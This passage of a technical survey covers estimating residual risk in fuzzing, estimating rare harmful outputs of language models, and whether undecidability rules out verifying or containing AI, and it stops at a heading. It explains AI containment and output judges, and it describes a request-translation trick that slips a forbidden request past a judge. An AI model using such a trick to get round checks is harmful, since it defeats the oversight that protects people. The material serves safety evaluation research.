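The discovery probability is also quite a loose upper limit on the residual risk. None of AFL's 63.6 million inputs caused a crash, so if they had been independent, the zero-failure rule would have put the probability of a crash below 5 × 10⁻⁸ with 95 per cent confidence. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether a fuzzer is still finding new behaviour in the program.

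### When one input runs a thousand blocks

An input takes only one path but runs many blocks, so if we count blocks, f₁/n estimates the coverage rate, which can be greater than 1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary program in which most inputs run 20 to 30 blocks, but a few enter a rarely used part and run about 1,000.

| Runs so far | Singleton blocks | Runs containing a singleton | Singletons divided by runs | Share of runs containing a singleton |
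|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

The 100th run is the first to enter the rare part, and it raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. A single run reached all the blocks in the rare part, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

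Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Ma and Chao had devised this method for Chinese poetry, where several rare characters can occur in the same line. A run that contains a singleton would have found something new if it had come last, and any other run would not. After 100 runs, three contain a singleton, so the estimate is 0.03.

Storing the blocks of every run would take too much memory, so Lee and Böhme's tool stores only the singletons, grouped by the run that first reached them. When a later run reaches one of these blocks, the tool removes that block from its group. The number of nonempty groups is the number of runs containing a singleton.

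They compared the two estimates on eight programs from FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers, running 20 day-long campaigns on each. To measure the true discovery probability at a given point, they ran as many inputs again as the campaign had run so far and counted how many reached new code. The new estimate's median error was about one fifth that of Good-Turing. A tester who stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen threshold would also waste about one seventh as much time with the new estimate. For the database SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached this threshold after 7 minutes, and Good-Turing after 356.

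The gain was much smaller for some programs. For the image library libpng, the new estimate's error was only 5 per cent lower, probably because libpng's runs are short and few singletons appear together.

Both estimates far exceed the actual residual risk, because most new code does not contain a bug. In four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, the new estimate's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing. A tester who relies on either estimate will usually test for longer than necessary.

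### Fuzzers that learn

All of this assumes the input distribution stays the same. It does for a *blackbox* fuzzer, which ignores what happens inside the program. Lee and Böhme made their fuzzer blackbox by switching off its feedback. Most popular fuzzers are *greybox*. They observe which code each input runs, save any input that reaches something new, and make small changes to saved inputs to produce more. Each discovery therefore makes nearby code easier to reach. The resulting error in the estimates is called *adaptive bias*.

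Suppose an image library immediately rejects a million inputs because their file headers are wrong, and then one input happens to have a valid header. A greybox fuzzer saves that input and begins to try variants of it, half of which might reach new code. Only one of the about one million runs so far contains a singleton, so the estimated discovery probability is one in a million when the true figure is one in two.

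Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzers substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who relies on them may stop far too early, since reaching the intended level of risk could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

One attempt to correct for this counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved an input. When Lee and Böhme tested it on greybox campaigns, its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another method estimates the discovery probability separately for each saved input and weights each estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses that input. Its estimates were about 70 times too high, or 33 times when Lee and Böhme counted runs instead of blocks. Overestimating is the safer error, but these estimates are too rough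 for deciding when to stop testing.

Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades as discoveries become rarer, because the fuzzer then seldom saves anything new. But the bias can still mislead for hours. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, but had risen to 4,944 six hours later.

### Estimating the total amount of reachable code

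The discovery probability concerns only the next input, but testers would also like to know how much code the fuzzer could reach if it ran forever. Liyanage and colleagues first looked for this limit directly, using data from week-long FuzzBench campaigns on 32 programs with 11 fuzzers, which took about 117 years of processor time in total. They found no sign of a plateau in 31 of the 32 programs. For most of them, each tenfold increase in running time added roughly the same amount of new code. On a graph with a linear time axis, this looks like levelling off because each gain takes ten times as long as the one before.

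They then tested seven formulas that ecologists use to estimate the total number of species. The simplest, the first-order jackknife, adds f₁, the number of species seen exactly once, to the number of species found. Another, by the statistician Anne Chao, adds f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. The idea is that if many species have turned up only once and few have turned up twice, many more are probably still missing.

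Fuzzing reached a clear plateau on five programs of fewer than 600 lines each. For these programs, six of the seven formulas gave estimates within 15 per cent of the total, after larger errors early on. Liyanage and colleagues also ran 30 week-long campaigns with the greybox fuzzer AFL++ on each of six real programs. The table shows average numbers of blocks.

| Program | Reached after one day | Estimated total after one day (seven formulas) | Reached after one week |
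|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer later reached more blocks than any of the formulas had predicted in total. All seven formulas produced such underestimates, which Liyanage and colleagues call *false peaks*, after the points on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit. The formulas could be wrong even when they agreed, as they were for gif2png and JsonCpp, where all seven predicted that nothing was left to find. For FFmpeg, their estimates still ranged from 22,685 to 75,424 after a week.

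Adaptive bias is only part of the explanation. In a simulation, Liyanage and colleagues treated the blocks found in a week as the complete program and gave each a fixed probability. The estimates came within 3 per cent of the total only after about a tenth of the inputs needed to reach every block. Before that, they contained almost no information about the total. Testers who don't know the total can't tell when they have reached this point.

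### Attempts to find out when the estimates are reliable

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests of 12 such formulas. It has no results because it is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the experiments. In the first test, the researchers plan to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, built so that the amount of reachable code is known, and check whether the formulas' 90 per cent confidence intervals contain that amount.

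The second test uses 32 real programs. To save memory, testers often group all inputs from a period such as 15 minutes and record only which code the group reached. Changing the period to 5 or 60 minutes should make no significant difference to the estimated total. A 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues already gives some reason for doubt. It found that similar estimates were unreliable in this way in mutation analysis, which plants artificial faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

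One proposed rule for greybox fuzzing is to trust the estimates once the number of singletons (elements seen exactly once) has fallen to the number of elements seen exactly twice. If all elements are equally likely, there are provably at least as many singletons as undiscovered elements from then on. The proof does not apply to real programs, where some code runs on every input and some on almost none. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the rule by comparing greybox and blackbox campaigns. This is also a registered report without results.

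The earlier JsonCpp campaigns look like a counterexample to the rule. After three hours, the jackknife estimate equalled the 1,095 blocks already reached, so there were almost no singletons. Under the rule, almost nothing should have been left to find, but the fuzzer reached 29 more blocks by the end of the week.

### What eventual convergence is worth

Liyanage and colleagues describe all seven formulas as consistent, meaning that with enough tests they converge to the true total. The plain count of elements reached so far also converges to the total if the fuzzer draws inputs from a fixed distribution, because the fuzzer eventually reaches every element it can. The formulas are therefore useful only if they get close to the total much sooner than the count does, and consistency does not guarantee that.

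Many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program may run most of its code only if that sequence is correct. A blackbox fuzzer that guesses eight bytes at random has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of getting them right, so at a million inputs per second it would need about 585,000 years on average. Until it succeeds, the numbers of singletons and doubletons are the same whether the check protects one block or a million, so any formula based on them gives the same estimate in both cases. Chao pointed out that any remaining discovery probability, however small, leaves room for arbitrarily many undiscovered species. She therefore offered her formula as an estimate of a lower bound rather than of the total.

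The total amount of reachable code is therefore like Chaitin's Ω, in that estimates converge to it without a known error bound. The discovery probability is easier to estimate because code that is almost impossible to reach hardly affects it. For a fixed input distribution, a tester can justifiably conclude that the fuzzer is unlikely to find anything new soon, but not that there is nothing left to find.

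Static analysis can find code that random inputs almost never reach, and Liyanage and colleagues recommend using it alongside the statistical estimates. If the analyser is sound, its count of reachable blocks is an upper bound on the true number, and the number the fuzzer has reached is a lower bound. For the small program tcas, the analyser SVF counted 63 reachable blocks and the fuzzer reached 60, so the true number would be between 60 and 63. For replace, another small program, the range is 104 to 228. More fuzzing can raise the lower bound, but if the other 124 blocks are unreachable, narrowing the range requires proving that they are.

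## Estimating rare behaviour in neural networks

A behaviour can be too rare for testers to observe and still matter once a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

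If a network's failure probability is very low in testing, failures can stay rare even if the inputs that cause them later become more common. But plain sampling would need about 400 billion runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10 per cent. Several other methods need far fewer runs, but they lack an error bound that holds for every program, as Hoeffding's does for plain sampling.

### Importance sampling

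*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one. Then

Pr(behaviour) = the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of B(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where B(x) is 1 if x causes the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the input's *weight*. As long as q gives every bad input some chance of coming up, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

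Suppose a program reads 20 random bits and fails only if all of them are 1. The failure probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. If we instead make each bit 1 with probability 0.9, the program fails in about 12 per cent of runs, and the failing input has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.84 × 10⁻⁶. If 122 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 0.122 × 7.84 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.57 × 10⁻⁷. The standard error is about 8.5 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 145 million runs to match that.

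Now suppose the program also fails if all 20 bits are 0. This doubles the true failure probability, but the new input has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ under the biased distribution. The same 1,000 runs would give the same estimate, which is now half the true value, and the data would contain no sign of the mistake. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because the missing input would have a weight of about 10¹⁴ in the extremely rare runs where it came up. Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful error bound here, because the bound grows with the largest possible weight. In practice, testers have to trust that the biased distribution covers all the main ways the behaviour can arise.

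### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It needs a score that measures how close an input comes to causing the event, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, where reaching the last one is the event itself. The probability of the event is then a product:

Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(score ≥ Lₖ, given score ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

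For the program that fails when all 20 bits are 1, the score could be the number of 1s, with thresholds at 14, 17, 19 and 20. The four probabilities are about 1 in 17, 1 in 45, 1 in 64 and 1 in 21. Their product is about one in a million, but each is large enough to estimate with a modest sample:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and record what share of them reach the first threshold.
2. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
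3. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that would take it back below the threshold. This makes the copies differ from one another.
4. Record what share reach the next threshold, and repeat until the last one. Multiply the shares.

Stefan Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2019. It works well only if inputs with higher scores are closer to causing the event. If a single 50-byte input triggers a back door, a near miss may score no higher than any other wrong input, which leaves the method without intermediate steps to follow.

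### Tests against known probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on three language models, with one, two and four layers, that were small enough for them to measure the true probabilities by brute force. The methods estimated how likely a model was to choose a particular token, such as a word or part of a word, as the most likely continuation of a random input. The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and texts that begin "He screamed:" and continue in random capitals and punctuation.

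For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), so these tokens would rarely appear in plain sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate how replacing each input token would affect the model's score for the target token, then favour replacements that raise that score. One method treats each input position separately. The other moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

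The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, record the numbers inside it, called *activations*, or its final scores, and extrapolate to rarer cases. They do not need to find an input that causes the behaviour. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but being uncorrelated does not guarantee this.

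Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by QLD. The method based on a normal distribution was only slightly more accurate than guessing the same probability for every token. The version of importance sampling that treated token positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that searched for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones. The results varied considerably between input distributions.

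Wu and Hilton measured accuracy with the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available outside such an experiment.

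Importance sampling cannot work when we cannot find inputs that produce the rare behaviour. For example, finding an input with a particular SHA-256 hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if we treat the function's output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use a model's internal structure, even though importance sampling performed best in their comparison.

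### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Wu and Hilton's models always output the most likely token, but chatbots usually sample tokens at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's *elicitation probability*. For a specific response, one can calculate it from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, even if the response would almost never occur.

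Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest in a much larger one. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a fixed power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which PT-LiRPA's stronger guarantee also depends on.

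In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, the main method was within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of its forecasts.

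Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled responses and counted a response as a success if it contained a keyword associated with useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks add up across queries, so the overall risk can be higher than that of the riskiest query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will produce the bad response.

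The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution and that the trend among the riskiest queries would continue. If one query in 50,000 uses a completely different trick, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no sign of it.

### Splitting in activation space

Multilevel splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing one word can completely change a model's response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies it to activations in a model's final layer, which can change by small amounts. The method, GA-AMLS, fits a probability distribution to the activations produced by ordinary inputs. It rates each activation by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. At each threshold, it moves the surviving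 activations around within the fitted distribution.

Tests of the method used Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. QLD generally overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

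The best method depends on which errors matter most. With a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With Wu and Hilton's penalty, which is harsher on underestimates, QLD did better than GA-AMLS. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer QLD, since it tends to overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

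Even the probabilities treated as true in this comparison are uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48 per cent. Another problem is that GA-AMLS may reach activations that no actual text can produce. Parulekar and Liu state that its estimates are not certified bounds.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

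Liu and colleagues estimate how often a model's random choice of tokens leads to a bad response to a fixed prompt. Their method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, comes from physics simulations. It starts many responses at once, then copies some and discards others at checkpoints.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and four have taken a dark turn. The method puts these four in one group and the other 96 in another, then randomly copies and discards stories until each group has 50. The total weight of each group stays the same, so each dark story now has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If five of the dark stories become toxic and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.004.

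The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, because the original model generates all the text and the weights account for the copying. But poorly chosen groups make it imprecise. A toxicity score based on only the first few words is not very informative, so Liu and colleagues first group responses by the model's activations and switch to the score later.

The table shows results for TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, on a prompt that leads to a toxic story with a measured probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk are existing methods that make toxic responses more common and then reweight them.

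| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

The best version still needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. Its standard deviation is larger than the probability, so a single run is unreliable. The average of 40 runs was within about 4 per cent of the measured probability, but this was partly luck, because the average has a standard error of about 25 per cent and the measured probability is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

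Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on requests for harmful content. With 1,024 samples per run, the version that uses activations had errors of 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for LMTailRisk. But the model complied with these requests between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent of the time, which is not very rare. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, plain sampling with 1,024 samples would produce about 27 harmful responses and be about as precise as the version that uses activations.

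Weighted ensemble estimation has a clearer advantage when the definition of harmful output changes after sampling. In one test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. When Liu and colleagues reused their existing samples, the weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent, while the two reweighting methods were off by about 60 per cent. The reweighting methods had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the original definition, so they missed many that only the new one included.

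### Calculating an average without running the network

Researchers can sometimes estimate a network's average output from its weights alone, without running it on any input. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary feed-forward networks, when the inputs are independent and normally distributed.

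Their method, *cumulant propagation*, summarises the activations in each layer with statistics called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how the activations depart from one. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

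Multiplying by weights is straightforward. If the activations have means μ and covariances Σ, then multiplying them by a table of weights W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. Functions such as ReLU require an approximation. Consider the tiny network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)),

where each input has mean 0 and variance 1. Using only means and variances, the calculation is as follows:

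1. ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and variance 0.341.
2. Their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682.
3. If the difference were normally distributed, the final ReLU would have an average output of √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329.

The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference is not normally distributed. For example, it is exactly 0 when both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums hundreds of weakly related terms, so its input is much closer to normal. Higher-order cumulants can then correct most of the remaining error.

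Tracking more cumulants takes longer but reduces the error. In a network with n neurons per layer, tracking them up to order K reduces the mean squared error to about 1/nᴷ. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, for a total on the order of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs on the order of n/ε² operations, which makes it faster by a factor of about n when the network is wide enough.

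This theorem requires a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other activation functions. It also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², with ε shrinking no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so it does not show that we can approximate the average output of one particular network to arbitrary precision. Nobody knows whether such a method can match sampling if the width stays fixed while ε keeps shrinking. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

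In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion. Their best algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

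The advantage is greater for rare events. In the networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output is a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, plain sampling does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The algorithm had a relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and still beat the alternatives at probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

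The theorem's guarantee is an average over networks with random weights. It implies that at most 1 per cent of such networks have an error more than ten times the root mean square, but the algorithm does not identify them. The confidence in a sampling estimate comes from the tester's random draws, so it applies to any network. The guarantee for cumulant propagation depends on the network's weights being random, and trained weights are not.

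Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would ignore them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less accurate as the weights stop being random.

### Can analysis always match sampling?

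The Alignment Research Center conjectures that analysing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation of that structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

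The *matching sampling principle* is a more precise version of the conjecture. For every type of network, there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the network's weights, there should be an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given the explanation, the algorithm should take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its average squared error should be no greater than that of estimating from 1/ε² samples. An explanation could meet these conditions just by containing the answer, so the principle requires one explanation to work for a whole range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

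The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the analysis so far suggests an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all give the output 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as only 100/2ⁿ until it had an explanation of why the output is always 1.

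ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 for 50 per cent of inputs, but it does so for 49 per cent. Across so many inputs, that difference is too large to be a coincidence. If it arises because parts of the circuit affect one another, the explanation can be a description of how they do so. If only ten of the bits matter, the explanation can be a list of those bits, and the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations of them. The argument depends on every such cause having a short explanation, which nobody has proved.

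The principle would also apply to arbitrary computer programs with a time limit, such as a million steps, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

A useful method would also have to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to build up the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms. The estimation algorithm would have to use this explanation without checking it. ARC suggests that checking it might multiply the running time by the number of weights, which is impractical for large models.

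Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances to train small image classifiers, but the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) goal of matching sampling is much more demanding. In 2025, ARC reported partial results for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, states that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest also uses networks with random weights.

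## Do undecidability theorems rule out verifying AI systems?

Some researchers argue that undecidability makes it impossible to verify that an advanced AI system is safe. The argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI systems are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything a Turing machine can.
2. Safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides such a property for every program.

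The conclusion that nobody can verify that any such system is safe doesn't follow from the premises. The third premise only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas the conclusion is about each particular system. Published versions of the argument add assumptions to close this gap, and their claims are more qualified than their titles suggest.

### A machine that can run any program

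Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They call a machine containable if some controller stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof that no perfect controller exists reuses the forbidden-string argument, replacing the string with a call to a routine named HarmHumans().

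To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. If one fixed program R can run all others, no algorithm can decide for every input whether R will do harm when given that input. So pointing out that Rice's theorem concerns all programs, while we care about only one, does not by itself answer the argument.

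But the result is weaker than it sounds, because it applies equally to an ordinary Python interpreter with unlimited memory and one dangerous command. A controller also still has two good options. It can block every input that it cannot prove harmless, which makes it sound but not complete, or it can run the program in isolation and intercept any call to HarmHumans(). The second option requires no prediction, because a program that never reaches the call does no harm. The real difficulty is recognizing harmful actions, which are not labelled in practice as they are in this example.

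In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but we don't conclude that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, because people choose what to do for reasons. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice. Its proposed restriction would also make AI agents less useful, because they now routinely write and run their own code.

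The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Whether an output is safe depends on the world as well as the program. For example, a command that deletes a user's home directory does no damage on a computer with nothing on it. And a property of the code, which Rice's theorem does not cover, can be enough to guarantee safety in some respect. If reading the code shows that a program contains no instruction that can write to the disk, directly or through other software, then the program cannot delete files.

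### Proofs about particular programs

CSER compares the situation to mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. To show how hard containment would be, they discussed the busy beaver problem and noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed never to halt, although nobody had proved it. Blanchard and colleagues have since determined whether each five-state machine halts, though the general problem remains undecidable.

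Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those for train scheduling. They consider it unusable for superintelligence, partly because programmers would write such a system in a Turing-complete language. But C is such a language, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4 behave only as a formal specification allows. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The proof rules out crashes and many common security holes, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code work correctly.

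The project took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernel's developers could also write down precisely what the kernel should do and design the code to make the proof easier. People who verify neural networks lack both advantages, and they have to work with an internal structure that came from training and that nobody designed.

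AI may reduce the human work needed to produce such proofs without weakening the guarantee. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that always finishes, so the model that writes the proof does not have to be reliable. Most of GPT-5's proofs that C programs could run forever were wrong, but a model can propose many proofs and a checker can reject the wrong ones.

### Systems built to halt

Deployed language models don't strictly meet the first premise, because they have finite precision and a fixed context window. An agent that can run programs and rent storage comes closer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can check every possible AI model, and they propose building models that we can check.

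One proposed approach assumes that we already have a *judge function*, a program that takes a model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Designers would start with components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of a feed-forward network takes a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers always halts. If the network's input has L bits, we can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and check whether the judge function returns true for every input and its output.

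Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment. Halting is not enough, because a version of Rice's theorem applies to programs that always halt. We also need a limit, fixed in advance, on input length or the number of steps.

A step counter provides such a limit, and Melo and colleagues recommend one. The software that runs language models already does something similar by stopping them after a set number of tokens. But an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever unless the loop has its own counter. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, after which the system must stay within a small set of final states, perhaps 32, that specialists could examine individually. An exhaustive check of 2⁸⁰ cases would cover inputs of only ten bytes.

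Their other proposal is to have the judge check each output before release, instead of checking the model. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. For example, if a network should output a probability, a final step can replace any number above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. This guarantees an acceptable output for every input and for a network of any size, as long as the network and the judge both halt.

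The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining a judge is the main practical difficulty, and that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. Melo and colleagues describe a related trick, in which an outside program translates a forbidden request into one the model will accept, then translates the answer back. The judge approves the model's output, but the combined system does harm.

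### One query and a threshold

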